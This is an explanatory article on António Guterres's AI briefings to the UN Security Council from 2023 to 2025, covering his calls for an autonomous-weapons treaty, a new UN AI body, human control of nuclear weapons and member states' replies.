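# António Guterres at the Security Council's debates on AI after 2023

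## What Guterres asked of the Security Council in July 2023

António Guterres has been Secretary-General of the United Nations since January 2017. He addressed the UN Security Council on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023, 19 December 2024 and 24 September 2025, and again in November 2026. At the July 2023 meeting, the Council's first formal meeting on AI, he welcomed the idea of a new UN body for the technology and asked governments to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

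### What the Council can do, and what he can do there

The Security Council is the 15-member UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them.

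The Secretary-General has none of this power. He is the organization's "chief administrative officer" under the Charter, and the United Nations says he may bring to the Council's attention anything that he thinks threatens the peace. He can warn and propose, but he has no vote, and governments are free to ignore his proposals.

Guterres also does not normally choose the topic. The Council presidency passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order. According to Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, the presidency usually consults the other members and then adds to the month's programme the events it considers important, which diplomats call "signature events". These matter most to elected members, who get one or two presidencies in a two-year term, though some members regard long thematic debates as a distraction from the Council's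 core work, according to Security Council Report's *December 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020).

AI reached the agenda in this way. The United Kingdom held the presidency in July 2023 and was preparing to host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. Four days before the meeting, its ambassador sent Guterres a concept note with the theme, three guiding questions and the speakers' names (Woodward, 2023, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*). The speakers were Guterres, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting.

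Guterres thanked the British for "the first debate" on AI in the Council, but in the Council's terms the meeting was a briefing. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), invited speakers address the Council at a briefing and its members may respond, while at an open debate states outside the Council can also ask to speak. In July 2023, Guterres therefore heard replies from the governments of only fifteen of the UN's 193 member states.

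Some of the Council's fifteen members doubted that it should be discussing AI at all. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us", according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Brazil wanted the structured, long-term discussion to take place in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. Ghana thought that work on principles for AI should not be left to the Council alone.

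### The warnings

Guterres began with generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, and said that it had "shocked and impressed" him. He told the Council that "never again will technological innovation move as slowly as today," noting that printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

Guterres acknowledged that AI already did some good in the Council's own field, where the UN and others used it to identify patterns of violence and monitor ceasefires. But he warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use it to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" and lasting psychological damage "on an unimaginable scale", and that this would take little money or skill. He said attackers were already using AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and on the UN's own peacekeeping and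 humanitarian operations, but he gave no example.

He was more tentative about disinformation, saying that generative AI "could be a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech". He cited social media as an example of tools that people had built for connection and were now using to undermine elections and incite violence. He gave one sentence each to malfunctioning AI systems and to the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics. He called that interaction "deeply alarming" but did not say how it would cause harm.

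Guterres attributed his gravest warning to the creators of generative AI, who he said had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" ("existential" here means threatening humanity's survival). He did not estimate how likely such risks were or argue for the claim himself, but he concluded from it that governments had a duty to act and would be "derelict" towards present and future generations if they did not.

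The two experts raised some points that Guterres had left out. Clark explained that a system able to help people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons, and said that companies were building AI as if they were building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Yi Zeng went further than Guterres and said, speaking for himself, that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. Polyanskiy still called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and said that experts would probably need years to establish what the risks were.

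### A new UN body on one of three models

Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. The public already had access to powerful models. AI tools could cross the world "leaving very little trace", unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

He still thought that the job required global standards, and that the UN was the "ideal place" to set them. He therefore welcomed "calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity, though he did not name those states or say how the entity should be designed. It would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and it would "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments, which he thought had a "huge skills gap", and support joint research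 on AI for development.

For inspiration he named three existing institutions, and they do very different work:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. Its staff visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material from civilian use to weapons, and its board can report a violation to the Security Council.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. National authorities write these into their own law and enforce them, and a state that departs from a standard has to notify the organization.
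- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses science. Researchers review the published work on climate change and report what is known and with what confidence. The panel makes no rules.

The choice among them decides how much authority states would have to hand over. An AI version of the climate panel needs little more than willing scientists and published evidence. An AI version of the atomic agency needs governments to let foreign inspectors into places they would rather keep closed, and it needs something for the inspectors to find. Here Guterres's own second reason works against the model he named first, because inspectors can weigh and seal uranium but cannot do the same with a file that anyone can copy. (Supporters of inspection tend to answer that the data centres and specialised chips behind the largest models are physical and countable. He did not raise the point.)

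Guterres's texts leave open which model the new entity should follow. The verbatim record joins the names of the three models with "and", as if the entity would draw on all of them. The version his office published, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has "or". His phrase about administering monitoring mechanisms suggests that he had more in mind than a scientific panel. But the United Nations policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), which he released two days later, mentions only the "possible creation of a new global body" and advises states to "develop a tailored approach" after studying all three.

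As a first step, he promised a group of outside advisers who would report on the options by the end of the year. He set up the group, called the High-level Advisory Body on AI, in October 2023. Its final report, in September 2024, did not yet recommend a new agency.

No Council member endorsed the entity as he had described it. China came closest. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that many of the Secretary-General's proposals "deserve our study", backed a central coordinating role for the UN and cited a Chinese policy paper in favour of an international mechanism open to all. The American representative did not address the idea. Russia rejected it in principle because it opposed any "supranational oversight bodies for AI". Mozambique was willing to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Clark, who did not mention the entity either,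 told the Council that a failed approach to regulation would begin with "grand policy ideas" without ways to measure what AI systems can do. He said there were then no standards for testing the most advanced systems. This is a serious difficulty for the first two models, because inspectors and standard-setters have to know what to test for.

### A weapons treaty by 2026

Guterres's one request with a date attached concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems, or autonomous weapons for short. Once someone has activated them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that searches an area and selects its own targets, as opposed to one that a pilot steers by remote control.

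States discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular kinds of arms, such as blinding lasers. Their expert group has worked on the issue for more than a decade, as the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), points out. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. By 2023 it had produced only a set of non-binding guiding principles, from 2018 and 2019, which Guterres cited as an "entry point" for further rules. Brazil's ambassador read the Council one of them, under which humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

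Guterres set out the binding rules he wanted for autonomous weapons in *A New Agenda for Peace*. According to UNLOPS, a UN liaison office, he presented it on 20 July 2023 as advice to governments for the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024. In it, he called on states to "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument", meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. The instrument should "prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems that function without human control or oversight" and that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", the law that protects civilians and others in war. It should also "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems".

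Guterres left out that last part, which is half of the plan, when he spoke to the Council. He mentioned only the prohibition. The ICRC calls the combination of a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest the "two-tier" approach, and stresses that the aim is not to ban them all.

Guterres defined the banned weapons as those that work without human control and that nobody can use lawfully. If both conditions must hold, a government could keep a fully autonomous weapon by maintaining that its own model complies with the law of war. His commentary in the United Nations brief suggests a broader ban. There he called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", and he made no exception for those that comply with that law.

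Guterres wanted a treaty concluded by 2026, but in July 2023 negotiations had not begun. That October, he and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked leaders to launch negotiations and conclude them by that deadline, UN News (2023) reported. Guterres could not start the negotiations himself, because under the CCW a state has to propose a new protocol. The Secretary-General, as the convention's depositary, then writes to all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, a negotiating conference follows. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts that majority at 65 states or more. By November 2026, the deadline was about to pass without a treaty.

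At the meeting, Ecuador called for a legally binding framework and a ban where sufficient human control was impossible. Malta also wanted a ban, and Switzerland spoke of "prohibitions and restrictions". China said that "autonomous machine killing" must not occur but did not mention a treaty. France, Japan and Russia referred to the Geneva talks, and Russia warned the Council against duplicating them. The United States did not take up the proposal.

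### Military AI, nuclear weapons and the Council's own part

Autonomous weapons are only a fraction of what armies do with AI. Planners also use it for logistics, intelligence analysis and choosing targets, often with a person making the final decision. The UN calls the whole field "AI in the military domain". Guterres asked for much less on this wider field than on autonomous weapons. He wanted states to develop "norms, rules and principles" through a multilateral process that also involved industry, academics and civil society, but he set no date and did not ask for a treaty.

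The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, promoted a rival text, a political declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States had drafted earlier that year and was inviting other states to endorse. The declaration would keep military AI accountable to a human chain of command. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that states might be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general. Guterres had made separate requests on the two subjects in 2023.

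In the brief, Guterres also recommended that each country adopt a national strategy for responsible AI, and that all countries agree on a framework for overseeing the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. These two recommendations attracted little comment.

Guterres went beyond the brief when he urged agreement on the principle that human control over nuclear weapons is essential and "should never be withdrawn". All five permanent members have nuclear arsenals, so he was addressing the states that would have to honour the principle. He did not ask them for a treaty or a way to check compliance. Yi Zeng made a similar appeal, and Ecuador said that it shared the Secretary-General's concern. None of the five permanent members responded to the request.

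Guterres addressed nearly everything on this list to UN members at large. He asked the Council itself to "exercise leadership" on AI and guide governments towards joint measures that would make AI systems transparent, accountable and subject to oversight. He did not say what those measures should be, and he did not ask for a resolution. Yi Zeng made the most concrete suggestion for the Council, which was to consider a working group on AI for peace and security. No member took up the proposal, and the meeting closed without a vote.

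## The December 2024 briefing under the US presidency

The outside advisers Guterres had promised in July 2023, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, finished their work in September 2024, three months before he next briefed the Council on AI. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they declined for the time being to recommend the proposed AI agency he had welcomed.

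### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The Advisory Body had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, among them Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Council in 2023. The members were asked to consider a new agency, and their first reason against one was political. After consulting widely, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Governments also showed little interest in "an expensive new organization". The members preferred proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

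They also criticized two of the three models that Guterres had named. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, they wrote, and AI weapons are likely to be neither. The International Civil Aviation Organization can tell civilian aircraft from military ones, but nobody can make that distinction for general-purpose AI. They thought a future agency could still borrow from both organizations. They considered the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change more immediately useful, because governments need a shared view of the science before they can agree on a response.

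The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence left the agency as an option in case the risks grew. It suggested that governments might reconsider if developers were close to building systems that nobody could control or contain, if systems appeared that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". It conceded that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, and it relied on regular scientific assessments to warn them in time. The plan's weakness is that, even after a warning, governments would still have to start negotiating an agency while the danger was already there.

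The advisers made seven recommendations instead of proposing an agency. The main ones were a scientific panel to report annually on AI's capabilities and risks, a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments, and a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. They wanted the dialogue held at the UN because most countries had no say elsewhere; 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and seven had joined all of them. They also proposed a small AI office within the UN, focused on civilian uses.

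Governments adopted the first two ideas at the UN Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, as part of an agreement on digital matters called the Global Digital Compact. Its text appears in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Compact commits governments to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would meet alongside existing UN conferences. They left the terms of both to later negotiations led by one developed and one developing country. They asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" but did not create the fund.

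The General Assembly had also passed its first two resolutions on AI that year, both by consensus. The United States introduced resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China introduced resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution binds governments, but the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's text.

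### Warnings about armies and resources

The United States held the Council presidency in December 2024 and made a meeting on AI one of its signature events. The Associated Press, in *Blinken is avoiding Ukraine and the Middle East* (2024), described the choice as an apparent attempt to find "a modicum of consensus" in a Council split over Ukraine and the Middle East. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting on 19 December, a month before his administration left office. It was again a briefing, so only the fifteen Council members replied.

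Guterres spoke much more about military uses of AI than he had in 2023, and he did not mention terrorists or criminals, whom he had warned about then. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds for AI military applications". He added that algorithms had "reportedly already been used in making life-and-death decisions", from assessing intelligence to selecting targets. He considered this erosion of human control over the use of force the most critical danger.

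Guterres did not name a war, an army or a system, and the word "reportedly" shows that he was relying on other people's accounts. Slovenia's representative was more specific, citing reports that AI was helping to identify targets in densely populated parts of Gaza, with large numbers of civilian casualties.

Guterres also warned of an "AI arms race" that could lead to misunderstanding, miscalculation and mistakes. In 2023 he had asked states to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. He now called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming" and said that "we must avoid it at all costs." Taken literally, this is a much stricter demand. It would forbid using AI to search satellite data for incoming missiles, which his 2023 demand would allow as long as a person made every launch decision. He did not say whether he wanted to rule out such uses.

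Guterres also gave two warnings that were new to his Council speeches on AI. He said that "quantum AI systems" could get through even the best protection and upend digital security overnight. The term "quantum AI systems" is imprecise, since the established worry is that quantum computers could break much of today's encryption with or without AI. He also said that data centres' energy and water use and the rush for critical minerals were creating "dangerous competition for resources". He gave no figures or examples to support the link between scarce resources and conflict.

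His views on other subjects changed little. He again feared that deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) could cause unrest, and added that they might trigger diplomatic crises. He made a more cautious claim about cyberattacks than in 2023, when he had said that AI-enabled attacks were already hitting critical infrastructure. In 2024 he said only that they "could cripple" it.

Guterres had also mentioned AI at other Council meetings that year. In March, at a debate on nuclear disarmament, he asked the nuclear powers for joint measures on the links between their arsenals and new technologies (*Disarmament Now Only Viable Path to Vanquish Senseless, Suicidal Shadow*). The "existential threat" in that speech was nuclear weapons. In June, at a debate on cyberspace, he said that AI-enabled operations were "multiplying the threat" and urged the Council to consider cyber issues in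 its existing work (*Amid Growing Cybersecurity Threats, Rule of Law in Digital Sphere Critical*).

### What he left out

In December 2024, Guterres did not repeat the gravest warning of 2023, that AI could pose existential or catastrophic risks, either as his own view or as that of the people who build it. He came closest in a passage about keeping humans in charge of decisions, when he said humanity's future should not depend on "the black box of an algorithm". Slovenia nevertheless credited him with calling AI "an existential threat", a phrase he had not used that morning.

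Guterres recalled that in July 2023 he had "welcomed calls from some Member States" for a new UN agency. He then listed later developments, including the two General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, which he called "the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance". He neither renewed nor withdrew the proposal for an agency.

He explained neither omission. Presumably he dropped the idea of an agency because his own advisers had recommended against it for now and he had a panel and a dialogue to get started. His silence on existential risk is harder to explain. The Advisory Body had deliberately concentrated on near-term risks, and he may have followed its lead. But he had only a few minutes to speak, and nothing he said contradicted his earlier warning.

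### Two years to regulate autonomous weapons

Guterres urged governments to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "swiftly", saying that every delay in agreeing on international guardrails increased the risk for everyone. He made his requests in French, so the English wording in the record is a translation.

Guterres kept his deadline for autonomous weapons but changed his wording. In July 2023 he had called for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some of these weapons. In December 2024 he told the Council that "we must establish new prohibitions and restrictions" by 2026. The word "restrictions" restores the half of his plan that he had left out of the earlier speech, which was to limit the autonomous weapons that a treaty would not ban. But he dropped the words "legally binding", and governments could put prohibitions and restrictions into a non-binding political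 declaration. He probably did not mean to invite that, since he said he was repeating his earlier call for a ban.

He also told the Council that no country should develop or use military AI that violates international law, and that this "includes relying on AI to select or engage targets autonomously". This wording classed autonomous targeting as a violation in itself, closing the loophole he had left in 2023 for weapons said to comply with the law of war. Governments had not agreed to this position. Russia's representative pointed out at the same meeting that their expert group in Geneva had yet to settle even basic terminology.

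Guterres did not repeat several of his 2023 requests, and said nothing about national AI strategies or a framework for AI in counter-terrorism. On military AI in general, he noted that the General Assembly would consider a resolution within days. He asked the Council's members to "lead by example" and to make sure that competition over new technologies did not endanger peace. This request concerned the members' own conduct and was more modest than in 2023, when he wanted the Council to guide other states towards common measures.

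Ecuador, Mozambique and Algeria called for binding rules on some or all military uses of AI. France and Japan backed the talks in Geneva, and Malta wanted them to reach a consensus. Blinken promoted voluntary guidelines for armed forces, which he said nearly 60 governments had endorsed. None of the fifteen members mentioned 2026.

None of them asked for the agency that Guterres had described in 2023, although Ecuador came close. Its foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, hoped that governments would one day create "a new international regulatory body" for AI hardware, despite their geopolitical conflicts. She did not elaborate, and nobody responded. Guyana and Sierra Leone were more interested in the global fund, which the Compact had not established.

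### Two scientists, neither of them alarmed

The experts who briefed the Council in December 2024 were much less worried about AI than those who briefed it in 2023, who had been at least as worried as Guterres.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was "no evidence" that current AI posed an existential risk. He did not think it was significantly more dangerous than search engines or textbooks. He called predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation "clearly" overblown, shortly after Guterres warned that AI was making truth indistinguishable from lies. LeCun did not mention weapons, the main subject of Guterres's speech.

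LeCun's denial covered the systems of 2024 and depended on their limits. He said they did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory and could not "really reason or plan". But he expected all these limits to disappear, and he had no doubt that AI would one day surpass human intellectual abilities. He said that such systems, probably over the next decade or two, would "do our bidding and remain under our control", because guardrails would shape their behaviour the way inviolable laws would shape people's. He did not explain how to build guardrails that a more intelligent system could not get around. Evidence that present systems are harmless cannot settle that question, so his reassurance about the future rested on his forecast alone. South Korea's representative, Hwang Joon-kook, did not share that forecast, and warned that threats to peace could come from "AI being out of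 human control" as well as from people who misuse it.

LeCun wanted governments to help train a free, open-source model in data centres around the world, and to unify their regulations so that they did not hinder open-source AI. His employer, Meta, had a stake in this policy. Anyone could download its Llama models, and by his count people had done so 650 million times since mid-2023.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, sat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the Advisory Body on AI. She worried that much AI innovation took place in only a few very large companies and countries, because training the systems requires so much computing power and data. She asked governments to invest in public research. Her main proposal was "a multilateral AI research institute", a network of research centres in which countries would pool money and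 experts.

The institute would also "set global norms for responsible AI development and deployment", rooted in democratic values. Here Li went further than the Compact, whose Scientific Panel is meant to assess evidence. Scientists can run a laboratory together even if their governments disagree on politics, but norms have little effect unless the main AI powers accept them, and China was unlikely to accept norms presented as democratic. No Council member took up the proposal.

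### A joint statement on nuclear decisions

Guterres asked in 2023 for agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but none of the five permanent members responded. On 16 November 2024, the presidents of two of those members, Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China, met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement together.

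US Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Council that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave a similar account. Guterres did not mention the two presidents' agreement.

The agreement is narrower than what Guterres was asking for. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries can still use AI in early warning, intelligence or advice to a president. A person with minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on may have little real control over the decision. The statement also provides no way to check compliance, and Russia, France and the United Kingdom were not part of it. Still, two rivals made a public commitment on one of the few points where Guterres had asked the nuclear powers for something specific.

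### Does AI belong in the Security Council?

Blinken proposed a larger role for the Council than Guterres did. He argued that it had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and would have to adapt to AI to remain responsible for peace and security. He asked members to use their collective power "to help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Unlike other UN bodies, the Council has enforcement powers, including sanctions that all UN members must apply. But there were no binding global rules on AI, and Blinken did not propose any.

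Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, because it was a global issue and the discussion should not be limited to fifteen countries. He said that the Summit of the Future had already outlined how the UN would deal with AI, and that the Council was not part of that structure. He said military questions belonged with the expert group in Geneva, and he thought it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. He also accused the United States of writing rules for others while exempting itself, and complained that it had just blacklisted four more Russian technology companies.

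China's position sounded similar but was more open, since Fu did not say that the Council should stay out of the issue. He wanted the UN to become "the main channel for global AI governance" because it is the most universal and representative international organization. He objected to small groups of countries making rules for everyone else, and to "small enclaves with high walls" in technology.

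Nebenzia's point about representation is fair, and Brazil and Ghana had made much the same point in 2023. General rules for AI would have little legitimacy if only fifteen governments wrote them. Yet wider participation did not always satisfy Russia. In October 2024, a General Assembly committee in which every UN member has a seat had voted on the resolution on military AI. Russia was the only Council member to vote against it, as Security Council Report noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), partly out of concern that the text would fragment the work in Geneva, where Russia can block any result on its own.

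His argument from the Summit of the Future is weaker still. Governments did not give the Council a role in the Compact, but the Council's responsibility for peace and security comes from the UN Charter. In October 2024, the Council had also agreed on a presidential statement in which it promised to consider scientific advances more systematically in its work. Such statements need the consent of all fifteen members, including Russia.

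Supporters of a Council role mostly wanted something more limited than Blinken did. Switzerland argued that some Council members had a special responsibility because they were leading developers of AI. France suggested that the Council use AI to monitor sanctions and consider the technology in its peacekeeping discussions. Slovenia proposed raising AI within the Council's existing mandates and called the Council's role "complementary" to the General Assembly's.

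Slovenia's version is the easiest to defend against Nebenzia, because the Council can ask how an army chooses its targets in a war already on its agenda without governing AI. But pursuing such questions would soon lead to a veto. Slovenia's example was Gaza, and the Associated Press pointed out that the United States, which had called the meeting, had frequently vetoed Council action condemning Israel's conduct there.

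## The September 2025 open debate under the South Korean presidency

In the nine months after the December 2024 briefing, the General Assembly passed one resolution on military AI and another on non-military AI. Both affected what Guterres could ask for next.

### One resolution on armies, another on everything else

South Korea and the Netherlands drafted resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, five days after Guterres's speech, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The earlier committee vote was 165 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial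 Intelligence in Military Domain*.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) makes few demands and bans nothing. It affirms that international law applies to military AI from design to decommissioning, encourages states to keep assessing the risks, and requests that Guterres collect governments' views, mainly on matters other than autonomous weapons.

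Russia explained its objections in a written submission, which Guterres published with his report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on weapons that use AI, and considered it premature even to set principles for their "responsible" use. It argued that Western countries were promoting a concept of responsibility that does not exist in international law. It also opposed any additional forum for discussing the subject. North Korea had sent no explanation by the deadline for submissions.

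Russia reasonably objects that the resolution is vague. It describes responsible AI as human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy, terms most governments would apply to their own weapons. But Russia's alternative is no more precise. Russia agreed that humans should control these weapons, then left each state to decide how and added that direct control "need not be the only option".

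Resolution 79/325 created the two bodies that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, four weeks before the Council met. Its terms are in the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Panel reviews existing research and issues one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel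 on Climate Change, the least demanding of the three models Guterres named in 2023.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. It lasts at most two days and is held alongside a larger UN conference. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. The first takes place in Geneva in 2026 and the second in New York in 2027. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting, so no government has to agree to its contents. The 2027 co-chairs must also consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. The Assembly may then reconsider the terms of both bodies in the session that begins in September 2027.

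Governments gave neither body its own budget. Guterres has to support them from existing resources, and anything more depends on donations. Governments also confined both to "the non-military domain", so the Panel can assess the risks of models that companies sell to the public but not how an army picks its targets, which was Guterres's greatest worry in December.

### Two reports from Guterres

Thirty-one governments and the European Union sent Guterres their views on military AI by the deadline of 11 April 2025. The United States was the only permanent member of the Council that did not. Some governments wanted a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law yet. Many insisted on human control, but some thought the usual phrase, "meaningful human control", was poorly defined or could hamper legitimate research.

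Guterres added his own conclusions to the United Nations report, dated 5 June. He accepted that AI could make military operations more accurate and reduce human error, which would benefit both civilians and armies. But reported uses in current wars raised concerns about human control and fighting in densely populated areas.

Guterres's main recommendation was that states take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI during the General Assembly session that opened that September. He noted that they had mostly discussed the subject outside the UN until then. Several governments suggested an open-ended working group, a UN forum that any member state can join, and Singapore said it would view one favourably. Guterres did not choose a format or say that the process should end in a treaty.

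He also encouraged regional organisations to develop confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, to make rivals less likely to misread each other. He asked states to watch how civilian AI products move into military use and to prepare for AI making chemical and biological weapons easier to acquire.

His other report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), is dated 2 July. The aim was to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* shows that governments had told him in the Compact to take account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund, but they had asked only for voluntary financing options.

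### A treaty "by next year"

South Korea held the Council presidency in September 2025, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired the meeting on 24 September, during the week when world leaders gather in New York. It was the Council's third formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the first at which states outside the Council could speak. Eleven of them spoke that afternoon. Lee then suspended the meeting until the next day because others were still waiting to speak.

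Guterres set out four priorities (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, automatic transcript). He began with human control over the use of force, saying that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". He repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and wanted states to agree on "a legally binding instrument by next year".

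Guterres again used the words "legally binding", which he had left out in December 2024, but dropped the "restrictions" he had added then. None of his three speeches to the Council so far had included his whole plan, which was a binding treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest.

He also said that human control and judgment must be preserved in every use of force. This requirement would apply beyond autonomous weapons, for example to an officer who approves targets suggested by software. He did not say how much time or information such an officer would need to exercise real control.

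None of the Council's fifteen members endorsed the 2026 deadline. France, a permanent member, agreed with Guterres that no weapon should make life-or-death decisions without human control, and it wanted a future international instrument. But it said that the expert group in Geneva must continue its work beyond 2026, so it was already planning for the deadline to pass. China wanted to prevent the emergence of autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, and Pakistan wanted to prohibit uses of AI without meaningful human control, but neither mentioned a date. The clearest support for a treaty came from Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, the president of Portugal, which was not a Council member.

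On nuclear weapons, Guterres asked for less than he had nine months earlier. In December 2024 he had wanted states to avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs". Now, according to the official UN press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he said that until states eliminate these weapons, any decision on their use "must rest with humans — not machines". Biden and Xi had already accepted this in principle in Lima. Like their statement, his wording leaves room for AI in early warning and intelligence.

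Guterres's formula may even be weaker than promises that other nuclear powers had made. His June report mentions a commitment by "certain nuclear-weapon States" to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least some of the analysis a leader receives before deciding, and his formula leaves that analysis out.

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, argued that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy. He said that in the recent conflict between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous loitering munitions (armed drones that circle an area before diving at a target) against another. He said it had also used fast cruise missiles able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Asif spoke for one of the parties to that conflict, so his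 account is not neutral.

### Armies, information and computing power

Guterres's second priority was for states to regulate military AI coherently, through legal reviews, human accountability and strong safeguards against misuse. In a legal review, a government checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon before doing so. He praised the summits on responsible military AI that South Korea and the Netherlands had started in 2023. Later in the meeting, Russia called these summits "destructive". Guterres also urged states to take up the dedicated UN process he had recommended in June.

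This request was more specific than his one in 2023, which called for norms on military AI without saying where states should negotiate them. He got a modest version of what he asked for. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by the SIPRI researchers Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026.

Guterres's third priority was protecting information in conflicts. He had warned about this before, and now he proposed specific tasks. He said governments, online platforms, media and civil society should work together to detect and deter AI-generated deception, including deepfakes aimed at peace talks, humanitarian access and elections. He also asked for "rapid and verified attribution" of information sources, but did not say who should verify it. Speed and verification conflict here, because a fake can do its damage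 within hours and the parties to a war will dispute any finding about who made it.

Finally, he asked governments to close the gap in AI capacity by investing in skills, infrastructure and more diverse data, and by giving poorer countries fairer access to computing power. He urged them to support the financing options in his July report but named no sum. African members of the Council spoke at length about the gap. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's population and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism".

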